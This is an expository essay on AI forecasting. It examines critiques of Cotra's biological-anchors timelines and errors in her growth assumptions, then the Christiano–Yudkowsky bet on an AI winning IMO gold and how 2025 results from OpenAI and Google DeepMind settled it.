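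### A late estimate or an upper bound

The first two objections imply that Cotra's date was unreliable, but not that it was too late. Moravec's forecast, after all, had been too early. Yudkowsky had his fictional Open Philanthropy ask how he could call the estimate both uninformative and predictably late. He conceded that there was "some justice" in the complaint and separated the two claims. He learned very little from the method, and he had concluded in other ways that Cotra's distribution was too late.

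Yudkowsky did argue that AGI would come sooner than forecast, because building a mind takes less computation as knowledge about AI accumulates. In 1960, he supposed, people with unlimited computing power could have got AGI only by rerunning something like evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. Cotra's estimate was already about ten orders of magnitude lower because gradient descent was known, and he expected further discoveries to bring the requirement closer to the computation needed to run one brain. He called this merely a clever argument for people who insisted on using biology, and did not derive a date from it.

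Karnofsky's main defence was that Cotra's model gives a soft upper bound. It estimates when people could afford one very wasteful route to transformative AI, which would arrive sooner if someone found a cheaper route. He expanded on this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the method. On this reading, Yudkowsky's new method was a reason to expect AI before Cotra's date, and Cotra had already acknowledged the point.

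But Cotra published 2052 as the median of what she called a "rough central estimate", not only as an upper bound. She thought that factors such as data, testing and regulation might delay transformative AI even when a project could afford the compute, and she weighed these delays against the chance of a cheaper route. Karnofsky's median was even later, around 2060, because he added time for the general burden of proof on surprising forecasts. Early arrival would therefore count against both medians, although it would be consistent with an upper bound.

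Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious generalisation that people always predict that strong AI is about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median around 2050, fitted it almost perfectly. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts matched the law only loosely, and that some people had used Cotra's analysis to reach median timelines of fifteen years or less. He added that if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040, which he took to be roughly Yudkowsky's view, Moravec's 1988 forecast would look extremely good.

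### The error in the growth rates

Cotra has moved her forecast earlier twice. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) she gave a median of about 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 35% by 2036. In 2025 she described her timelines as about a year later than those of another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, at the 25% mark and one or two years later at the median, which implies 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. These dates are for a weaker milestone than transformative AI, so her forecast has changed less since 2022 than it appears. One participant in the discussion thought the stronger milestone would add only about two years to the median.

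Alexander looked for the cause in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a related model by Tom Davidson, which Crox had checked against Epoch AI's data and projections. The comparison is in effective compute, the amount of training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, and Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7 times. (The halving times in the worked example imply only about 2.5 times a year. The 3.6 is presumably higher because Cotra expected spending to rise unusually fast until 2025.)

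Effective compute increases about 600-fold in five years if it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and about 140,000-fold if it grows by a factor of 10.7. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it reaches 10^33 in about 2038 at the slower rate and about 2030 at the faster one. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, although that model, unlike Cotra's, allows for AI speeding up AI research.

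Measured in orders of magnitude, roughly three-quarters of the error came from algorithms. Cotra assumed that they became about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Raw compute also grew faster than she expected, at 3.6 times a year instead of about 2.8, partly because companies were training models for longer. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, even though their forecast of a vast expansion in data centres must have looked bold.

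Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best such model of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which meant the compute required had halved every sixteen months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers had been able to optimise directly for a narrow image test but could not yet do so for transformative AI.

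That adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it was the smaller part of the error. A halving every sixteen months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, still far below 3.0. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the easy improvements. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019.

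Alexander could have noticed how much this number mattered when he tested the model himself in 2022. He made algorithms improve faster, but he also slowed the fall in prices, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth and changed the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But he had changed several inputs in opposite directions, so the test could not show how sensitive the model was to any one of them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research did better that year. He expected faster algorithmic progress and complained that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values instead of distributions for important growth rates.

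One reader of the 2026 review doubted that a single number explains Cotra's revisions. Her 2022 update listed about five reasons for shorter timelines, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. A participant in another discussion remembered adjusting the original spreadsheet to suit his own views and getting a median of about 2030. This flexibility somewhat supports Yudkowsky's first objection, since a method that can yield either 2030 or 2050 doesn't constrain the date much by itself. But people can measure algorithmic progress and the growth of compute, and Epoch AI's measurements favour the faster version.

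Nobody has measured the other half of the calculation, how much compute transformative AI requires. Transformative AI had not arrived by October 2026, so Alexander's judgement that the 2050s no longer seem plausible depends on newer forecasts, some of which use similar reasoning. The 2030 date is a corrected output of the model and remains unconfirmed.

### The right direction by another route

If AI does arrive well before 2050, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's distribution was too late, but much less right about why. He had emphasised a new method that would make her calculation irrelevant, and Alexander found in early 2026 that no such shift had happened. The nearest candidate was test-time compute, which spread from 2024 and lets a model work longer on a problem before it answers. Alexander considered it too small a change to count as the kind of break Yudkowsky had predicted.

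Alexander gave Yudkowsky credit for a looser argument. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or researchers would use the extra decades to find something better, and either would mean a date before the 2050s. So far the first has looked more likely. This was sound reasoning, but an either-or claim is easier to get right than a claim about a mechanism, and Yudkowsky spent most of his essay on the second possibility.

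Yudkowsky's essay mentions mixture-of-experts, a technique for training a network in specialised pieces, as an example of an advance within deep learning. He didn't expect it to succeed, but said that even an advance of that size would invalidate Cotra's numbers if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years. Progress at three times a year is well above that threshold. His minor point about ordinary improvements therefore describes what happened better than his major one about new paradigms. His prediction about GPT is harder to judge, because it concerned the exact architecture and training techniques of 2021, and AI companies have since changed both while still using deep learning.

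The difference matters for A as well as T. If AGI came from a completely unfamiliar method, alignment researchers might have to discard much of what they had learned from earlier systems. The longer deep learning lasts, the weaker this reason for pessimism becomes. Its persistence would not affect Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try, which depends on how capable a system is, not how it was built.

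### What the disagreement is worth in bits

By 2025 Yudkowsky was claiming credit for having been right about Cotra's report, and people on LessWrong argued over how much he deserved. A commenter who declared a bias as a friend of Cotra's thought he was greatly overstating it. Cotra had given AGI about a 15% chance before 2036, and the friend guessed that she would have put about 10% on the years from 2025 to 2036. Someone with short timelines might have said 40%. If AGI arrives in those years, that person's advantage is

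log₂ (0.40 ÷ 0.10) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

The friend did not think this was massively better forecasting. If AGI doesn't arrive in those years, which the friend still considered plausible, Cotra gains log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.60), or about 0.6 bits.

Comparing medians makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Another commenter gave the example of a 52-year-old American woman in 1990, who could expect to live about thirty more years. About 5% of such women died by the age of 67, but their deaths didn't contradict that estimate. Cotra's forecast, with a median of about 2050, likewise gave a meaningful chance of a much earlier date.

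The two bits depend on the friend's guesses. Someone else in the thread looked up the model's own chart, which gives 7.7% by 2030 and 17.4% by 2036. Those are the probabilities that a project could afford the training run by each date, so they are not quite probabilities of AGI, and they include the years before 2025. Replacing the 10% with 17.4% shrinks the advantage to about 1.2 bits.

Nobody can award the bits yet. Someone who now thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2036 should expect the person with short timelines to gain about 0.7 bits (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.6).

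Yudkowsky's forecast is also hard to score, because the 40% isn't his and his "well before 2050" doesn't give a probability for 2025 to 2036. Cotra's friend complained that Yudkowsky had never made concrete public predictions about AGI's date and so was poorly placed to criticise people who had. Cotra's revision is easier to score, since she published both sets of numbers. Her 2020 model gave about 9% by 2031 and 11% by 2032, against the 50% she gave in 2025. If AI reaches the milestone by then, her later forecast scores a little over two bits better than her earlier one, minus something because the 2025 milestone is weaker.

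## The terms of the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on an Olympiad gold medal

Yudkowsky never gave a probability to compare with Cotra's, but he did give one in a bet with Paul Christiano a few weeks before he published his essay on her report. In November 2021 the two disagreed about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, with Christiano settling on a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky on 16%. They staked no money. Yudkowsky won the bet in 2025.

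Christiano, whose alignment schemes Yudkowsky would dismiss in his April 2022 post, was at the IMO in 2008. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is about the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, in which very powerful AI transforms the economy before incredibly powerful AI exists. Yudkowsky expected a sudden, or "hard," takeoff, with little effect on economic growth beforehand.

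### How the IMO awards gold

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to attempt three problems, and they must write complete proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. According to the IMO, the problems are meant to get harder in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so problem 3 should be the hardest of the first day and problem 6 the hardest of the second.

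A jury of team leaders sets the score needed for a gold medal after the marking. It chooses the boundaries so that about half the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, which means about one contestant in twelve wins gold. In 2021, the year of the argument, 52 out of 619 did, according to figures in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026). Since 2015 the jury has debated the boundaries using charts of how many medals each choice would produce, without seeing the scores, to make it harder for leaders to vote for their own teams.

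The boundary therefore depends on how hard the students found that year's problems. Four complete solutions (28 points) are enough for gold in some years, but a contestant needs five in others. A problem that most students cannot solve may be easy for a machine, and this mattered a great deal to Christiano's estimate.

### From takeoff to theorem proving

Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* in a live chat in September 2021, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript that November. In the comments, Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. He thought Yudkowsky's view led to bad predictions about ordinary events, and said he would take it more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out about as good as his own. He also wanted the predictions in advance because he didn't trust his own hindsight. Yudkowsky suspected they would mostly agree about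 the near future, since both would extend straight trend lines for as long as there were any. They did not find a bet on most of the subjects they tried.

Christiano had mentioned automated theorem proving as a possible bellwether, because people could use it to assess large models without spending billions of dollars on infrastructure. Yudkowsky said he might be the more optimistic of the two, at least about "non-profitable amazing demo feats", and asked what Christiano thought theorem provers would be unable to do within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. It was more of a target than an event, and *Automatic Theorem Proving Competitions* (Rute, 2023) calls it an "aspirational competition". Christiano thought a win was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median guess, made almost without thinking, was that in five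 years automated solvers would solve 10% of the problems shortlisted for the IMO, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities.

Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all by a run of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and an IMO gold in 2024. The existing algorithms seemed a bit weird to him, as though the field still lacked one key idea, like the combination of neural networks and tree search that made AlphaGo possible. He acknowledged that he hadn't looked at any measurements of progress. Christiano replied that he put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%. He soon raised this to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for gold by the end of 2025.

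Yudkowsky arrived at his 16% casually. Another participant pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was "at least 16%", and added that he would have to look into things before he could say how much more. He later said he had doubled a Metaculus forecast that struck him as absurd. He was not claiming to know anything about the mathematics that Christiano didn't.

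Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought the bet would look much better if it were about something Yudkowsky considered well over 50% likely and Christiano didn't, such as reaching a lower rank in the contest. Yudkowsky thought such a question would be extremely hard to find, because he would put little about the future above 75% apart from obvious certainties. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky spread his probability more widely than other people, so giving enormous progress a 16% chance did not commit him to expecting moderate progress.

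Yudkowsky also doubted that anybody could rule out an achievement four years ahead, since he thought his two-year limit on timing new technologies applied here too. He had once asked a gathering of AI luminaries to name the least impressive thing that definitely couldn't be done within two years. After a silence, one of them named Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. AI systems passed that test the year after the two years ran out. Christiano answered that he could see further ahead in some subjects than in others. Four years already felt like a short horizon to him in this case, because theorem proving had attracted little money and somebody could still scale it up enormously.

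### Christiano looks at the problems

Christiano based his first figures on his memory of 2008. He assumed that gold usually required solving five of the six problems. He guessed that easy automation with no deep learning might solve 5–10% of IMO problems, and that a fairly serious effort with somewhat better deep learning might solve 20–40%, which would fall well short of gold.

He then read through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each, and found that he had significantly underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold. He judged gold unlikely in four of the years and tough but possible in another four. He could imagine a machine winning it in 2011 and 2015. An AI would also get a new attempt every year, so it would eventually get one of the easier papers. He wrote that he felt bad about his 4% and deserved to lose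 some points for it whatever happened.

The 2015 IMO shows how a machine might be lucky with the problems set. A commenter who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar but harder contest, went through the five easiest 2015 IMO problems. Two were geometry problems that a program could translate into polynomial equations and solve by long calculation. The others were an easy combinatorics problem, an equation to solve in whole numbers and an equation to solve for a function. A program built for these types might score 35 points without making any progress on problem 6, which was also combinatorics. Juries for human contests don't worry about this, because the calculations would take a good contestant more than a few hours.

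Christiano therefore doubled his probability of an AI winning gold to 8%. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problems, which he was more confident would remain out of reach.

Christiano explained the change in July 2025, in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* He called his early estimates a classic case of overestimating how difficult the tasks in one's own field are, made worse because Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which they most disagreed. He had revised his estimate within a week, without seeing any progress in AI, so he didn't think the early figures were much evidence of his skill at forecasting AI. That seems fair for the 1% and the "significantly more than 5 years". But he also thought that the same bias, together with a wish to be consistent, had held down his final estimate of 8%.

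### The terms of February 2022

In early 2022, OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many problems from American school contests and two from the IMO. The announcement prompted Christiano to write the predictions down properly in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and offer a last chance to adjust them.

| Event, at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold | 8% | 16% |
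| An AI built before the contest solves the "hardest problem" | 4% | No figure |
| An AI wins bronze or silver | About 20% | No figure |

Only the first row of the table was a bet. Christiano had hardly thought about the 20%, and he said that a bronze or silver would earn Yudkowsky no credit unless he also made predictions about those medals. Yudkowsky first gave his figure as "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to raise it, emailed him, and then treated it as exactly 16%.

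The AI would compete under the Grand Challenge's time limits and most of its other conditions. Yudkowsky rejected the requirement that the AI's makers release it as open source before the first day of the contest. He called this a foolish real-world obstacle that could make a prediction false even if the technical capability existed, and he wasn't predicting what companies would publish. Christiano didn't care about the requirement either, since he didn't expect anybody to release the model's weights.

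Yudkowsky had written about the capability "existing by end of 2025", which an AI might demonstrate on past IMO problems it hadn't trained on, but Christiano's wording required the AI to be built before the contest it entered. An AI finished in October 2025 could therefore satisfy Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's. Christiano preferred his own because it was more precise and avoided an argument about whether the AI had already seen the answers. He later wrote that he would probably have given 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and a much higher probability if it could attempt any past IMO at any time. Manifold also eventually listed the qualifying years as 2023 to 2025 instead of 2022 to 2025.

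Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano spelled out how he would judge the result. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal system that a computer can check, but it would get no partial credit. It had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. They also could not enter a hundred systems and report whichever one won gold, although a single system could generate many candidate proofs and choose among them.

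### Which problem counts as the hardest

Christiano would have liked to pick the hardest problem after seeing each exam, but he thought it better to commit to a rule in advance. The rule designated problem 6 as the hardest unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In those cases it designated problem 3. Christiano avoided geometry because he expected that a determined programmer could solve most IMO geometry problems without AI. He favored combinatorics over algebra because combinatorics problems tend to need an idea specific to the problem.

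Readers soon found a weakness in the rule for choosing the hardest problem. One pointed to problem 3 from 2005, an inequality that a program could prove in one line by writing an expression as a sum of squares. If problem 6 had been geometry that year, the rule would have selected this inequality. The reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem", as defined, than to win gold.

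Christiano agreed that this might well be right. He put the chance of a three-variable inequality in the hardest slot at 2–3% a year, or about 10% over four contests, and thought a serious effort would solve one about half the time. That route alone gives a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had given for the whole event. He kept the 4% estimate, but said that if an AI succeeded by solving such an inequality, it would be fair to mark him down, though more for careless forecasting than for a mistaken view of AI. If Yudkowsky wanted to bet on the hardest problem, Christiano might have asked to reword the bet first.

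### One bit against an eighth of a bit

Christiano measured the stakes in bits of epistemic credit, scored in the way described earlier for Ana and Ben. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains

log₂ (0.16 ÷ 0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

If no AI wins gold, Christiano gains

log₂ (0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

which is about an eighth of a bit. Suppose that each of them starts with 1,000 points of credibility, and that they divide the 2,000 points afterwards in proportion to the probabilities they gave to the actual result. A gold medal leaves Yudkowsky with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667. Without one, Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky 955. Christiano was risking 333 points to win 45.

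Those odds are fair between someone who forecasts 8% and someone who forecasts 16%. By his own probability, each man expected to gain only about a twentieth of a bit. The bet broke even at a probability of just under 12%, so anyone who thought gold was more likely than that should have expected Yudkowsky to gain.

The lopsided payoff also means that Yudkowsky could win the bet even though he had given an 84% chance that no AI would win gold. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two if one did, and asked him to state a higher probability in advance if so. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. At 32%, he would have stood to gain two bits, but Christiano would have gained 0.44 bits from a failure instead of 0.13.

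Christiano first wrote that a forecaster who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold medal, and Christiano 1.1 times the weight otherwise. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested factors of more like 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano basically agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets. When the probabilities were 4% and 12%, he had calculated that eight such bets would double his relative weight if they all went his way, and would multiply Yudkowsky's by about 1.5 if just one went the other way.

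### The updates Christiano promised

Christiano also said how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take it as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and as a sign that his own error bars were too narrow. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and still couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would change his views in the same direction, but by less.

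In terms of odds, the first change is a doubling, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the second is an increase by a factor of about 2.3, from 3:7 to even. He gave no figures for how he would update if there was no gold, but since he put the chance of gold at only 8%, he couldn't learn much from its absence. To be consistent, he would have had to lower his two probabilities only to about 24% and 28%.

The first update concerns T, the time left before AGI, and the second concerns how sudden the change will be. Christiano thought a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and where people directed it than on slow, smooth scaling.

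In the same post, Christiano explained why the bet was mostly uninformative. It simply tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the bet didn't distinguish between their views of intelligence. Theorem proving had almost no trend, so the bet couldn't test whether trends are a good guide. Christiano expected smooth progress in areas where many people compete and invest heavily, but theorem proving was neither crowded nor worth much money.

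If the bet hardly bears on whether progress is continuous in the areas that matter, as these reservations suggest, the promised move from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff looks large. Christiano could say that a sudden success in a neglected field shows how much a little money and effort can achieve, and that an important field might be neglected in the same way. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, which came out of small projects at the edge of much larger fields. But the argument works only if the gold medal comes from a cheap, specialised effort. A gold medal won by a general-purpose system that companies had spent billions on would be weaker evidence for a hard takeoff and probably stronger evidence for early transformative AI.

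### Readers who thought gold more likely

Some readers of the terms thought both men's probabilities were too low. One gave 30%, based only on an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Another would have taken Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, and believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. He admitted that the bet made him uneasy, because he wanted Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position and his own probability to be closer to 50%.

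The commenter from the Romanian jury gave no probability for a gold medal, but thought it more than 50% likely that AI could solve an easy IMO combinatorics problem by 2024. Since geometry was already within reach, an AI that could do this would need only one or two medium problems in algebra or number theory to win gold. Christiano thought this quite plausible, but expected that in a typical year there would still be problems an AI couldn't solve.

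A reader set up the market on Manifold to resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One early trader bet the price down from 58% to 40% and considered that a bargain. Even at 40%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about a third of a bit from the bet. Early prices in a small play-money market are weak evidence, and the same trader complained that a bet lasting almost four years tied up money that could earn more elsewhere, so few people had much reason to correct the price.

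## How the Olympiad bet was settled in 2025

The bet covered the contests of 2022 to 2025, and nobody announced a medal-level result at the first two. In those years, AI improved at easier mathematics faster than forecasters had expected. One trader on Manifold pointed out that within a year AI had far exceeded a set of forecasts for MATH, a collection of school competition problems with short answers. In 2021 Alexander Wei, then a doctoral student, had forecast that AI would solve 30% of the same problems by July 2025, and he thought everybody else was too optimistic. By July 2025 he worked at OpenAI, and he announced that its model had reached gold at the IMO.

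### Silver in 2024

Google DeepMind made the first serious attempt in July 2024, when it ran two systems on that year's problems. It published the result in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The threshold for gold that year was 29 points.

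For some months, AI had seemed close to being able to solve Olympiad geometry problems. A commenter under Christiano's post noted that a program combining a language model with symbolic methods could solve 27 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, compared with 25.9 for a typical gold medallist. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was on track to win.

The 2024 result did not count towards the bet because it was a point short of gold and the systems took too long. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, DeepMind said the systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. Students get four and a half hours for three problems. Some people thought the time limit was a weak objection, since more computers working in parallel might have shortened the search, but DeepMind had not shown that they would.

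People also translated the problems into Lean by hand for the systems. This was a weaker reason to reject the result than it may seem, because the rules Christiano posted a year later let people formalise the questions in any reasonable way, as long as the formal version would not meaningfully help a human contestant.

Problem 6 was harder to judge. It asked for the smallest number with a certain property, and Christiano's rules required the AI to find such answers itself, but the Lean statement that AlphaProof proved already contained the answer, 2. The AI had apparently found it, because Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who helped assess the solutions for DeepMind, explained that nobody had told the system what to prove. It generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples and then worked on a shortlist.

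Christiano thought the silver medal fitted his expectations of what machines could do. In 2022 his main worry had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when 28 points were enough. He thought such a system had a reasonable chance at problems 1 and 4, which are usually the easiest, and at geometry, inequalities in three variables, and equations whose unknowns are functions or whole numbers. He estimated that solving all of these is enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

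If somebody had entered such a system in all four contests, and the contests were independent, its chance of winning at least one gold would have been between 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) and 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). Christiano's 8% was far lower, so most of the difference must have come from his doubt that anybody would build the system in time.

### The rules before the 2025 contest

In early 2025, traders on Manifold argued about whether a test on the 2024 problems could settle the bet. One wanted somebody to try o3-mini, a new OpenAI model, on them. If it won gold without having seen the problems in training, the trader would have asked Christiano and Yudkowsky to call the bet settled, "at least in spirit". Another trader, Eric Neyman, replied that the terms required an AI built before the contest. He added that if a model won gold on the 2024 problems but every model failed in 2025, the market should resolve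 to no. Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

Shortly before the contest, he posted his full rules on Manifold. He would concede if there was "a credible public announcement" that an AI built before 15 July had answered enough of the 2025 questions fully correctly to win gold. Apart from the limits on time and repeated attempts, most of the rules covered what he would do if a company left something out.

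Christiano would accept a company's grading of its own AI if the marks looked defensible, and he did not want to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. If the marks were seriously in doubt, he would imagine an effective team leader arguing the AI's case before the jury, and would resolve the bet to his own probability that the AI had earned gold. He would be stricter about time. If a company did not say how long its system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computation, he would assume that it had taken more than four and a half hours.

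He also had to judge whether a company had adjusted its system after seeing the problems. If a company made its attempt less than a week after the IMO, he would assume it had not, unless there was a clear sign otherwise. He would trust a company less the longer it waited, since one whose system was ready before the contest had no real reason to delay.

The two men's versions of the bet still had different deadlines. Christiano hoped they would both use his, which required somebody to build the AI before the contest rather than by the end of 2025. If Yudkowsky claimed victory because an AI solved the July problems in, say, November, Christiano would not love it but would not think it crazy, because they would have predicted different events. He expected the market to resolve to yes in that case too, since it needed an acknowledgement from only one of them. He invited Yudkowsky to explain how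 he would judge the result.

The market's price had once reached 85%, which a trader called a "pretty crazy vibeshift" from a year earlier, but on 12 July 2025 it stood at 45%. The exam was only days away, so any system that was going to win had to exist already, and traders were mostly guessing at what companies had not announced. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that the best general-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 USAMO, a similar American contest. One forecaster still gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, nearly all of it from cases where the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem.

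### Thirty-five points

The students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google DeepMind on 21 July. Both companies' systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, so each scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold.

Both companies used large language models that reason at length before answering, rather than formal theorem provers. They had trained these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

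| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | An experimental reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Questions and answers | Official problem statements, with proofs in ordinary language | The same |
| Time | Two sessions of four and a half hours | Within the four-and-a-half-hour limit |
| Method | General-purpose reinforcement learning and a lot of computation while answering | Reinforcement learning on proofs and problem-solving, with several lines of reasoning explored at once |
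| Mathematical help | Curated training data, but no tools or internet access during the exam | A collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |

Willison found this much more impressive than the 2024 silver medal, because a single model had won gold within the time limit without anyone translating the problems for it.

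The two results differed most in how they were graded. The coordinators who mark the IMO use a marking scheme, set before the exam, that covers the typical kinds of partial progress, according to Chen (2025), who has done the job and describes it in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. Google DeepMind arranged for coordinators to mark its proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark each of its proofs independently and then agree on a score. The IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to take part in a Lean version of the contest, but OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Its researcher Noam Brown said that nobody had approached it about an ordinary-language version, in a post copied to the IMO Grand Challenge forum (Lean Zulip, *openai claiming gold medal results*, 2025).

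The cutoff was 35, so either system would have missed gold if it had lost a point. This matters more for OpenAI's result, because its proofs used clipped, half-grammatical sentences that some readers found very hard to follow. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explained that a messy or non-standard proof takes much longer to mark, because coordinators have to work out whether it is valid and how serious any gap is. Official coordinators might have given OpenAI 34 points and a silver medal. Christiano had said that he would not quibble over a point, and Google DeepMind's official marks were enough to decide the bet anyway.

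The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points and said the graders found its solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that he also said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computation the models used, whether people had helped, and whether anybody could reproduce the results. So the evidence that the systems kept to the time limit and worked unaided comes from the companies.

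Terence Tao, a mathematician who won IMO gold, declined to comment on any result unless its makers had disclosed their method in advance. He imagined a team of students who might not reach bronze under normal conditions. They might reliably win gold if their leader gave them several days for each question, rewrote the questions in a more convenient form, let all six work together, or submitted only the best of their six answers. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if it did badly.

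Tao's objection is a good reason not to rank the models against students or against each other. It matters less for the bet, because the bet's terms were more generous than the students' rules. Christiano let a system try many approaches at once and select one proof to submit. He also let a hundred companies try separately and counted the bet as lost if any of them succeeded, so unreported failures by other companies didn't affect the result.

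The Manifold price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A commenter under Christiano's 2022 post thought OpenAI's claim did not yet meet the standards of the bet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. According to a later comment, the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky gained the one bit at stake. Both announcements had come within a week of the exam and concerned the 2025 problems, so the two men did not need to settle what "by the end of 2025" meant.

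### The hardest problem

Christiano's other prediction, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests, turned out differently. His rule depends on the subjects of problems 3 and 6 in each year. The table gives the subjects for 2025 and summarizes how the two systems did, from Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The difficulty ratings are by Evan Chen, the coordinator mentioned above, who also coaches the American team. A rating of 25 is medium and 50 is what he calls "brutal".

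| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | How the two systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it much as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Found neither the answer nor a proof |

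Neither of the rule's two exceptions applied in 2025, so problem 6 was the "hardest problem" and both systems failed it.

The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The best arrangement uses far fewer tiles than the obvious guess of 4,048, but it is hard to find and even harder to prove optimal. OpenAI's model submitted no solution, and Wei said it "knew" it didn't have a correct one.

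In 2024 the rule selected problem 3, which DeepMind's systems had not solved. They did solve problem 6, but that problem was algebra, an equation to solve for a function. Problem 3 was combinatorics, about a sequence of whole numbers in which, after some point, each term is the number of times the previous term has already appeared. That combination is one of the exceptions, so problem 3 was the one that counted. Nothing counted in 2022 or 2023 either, so the event to which Christiano gave 4% did not happen.

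Christiano's escape seems to have been more than a technicality. Chen rated the hardest problem that AlphaProof solved at 40, which is difficult by human standards, but Christiano had wanted to avoid functional equations like this one because he thought a machine could solve many of them without much insight. Epoch AI likewise did not think AlphaProof's solution was very insightful, and found it interesting mainly because the system had managed a proof at all. Even if the rule had selected problem 6, the time limit would probably have ruled out the 2024 attempt.

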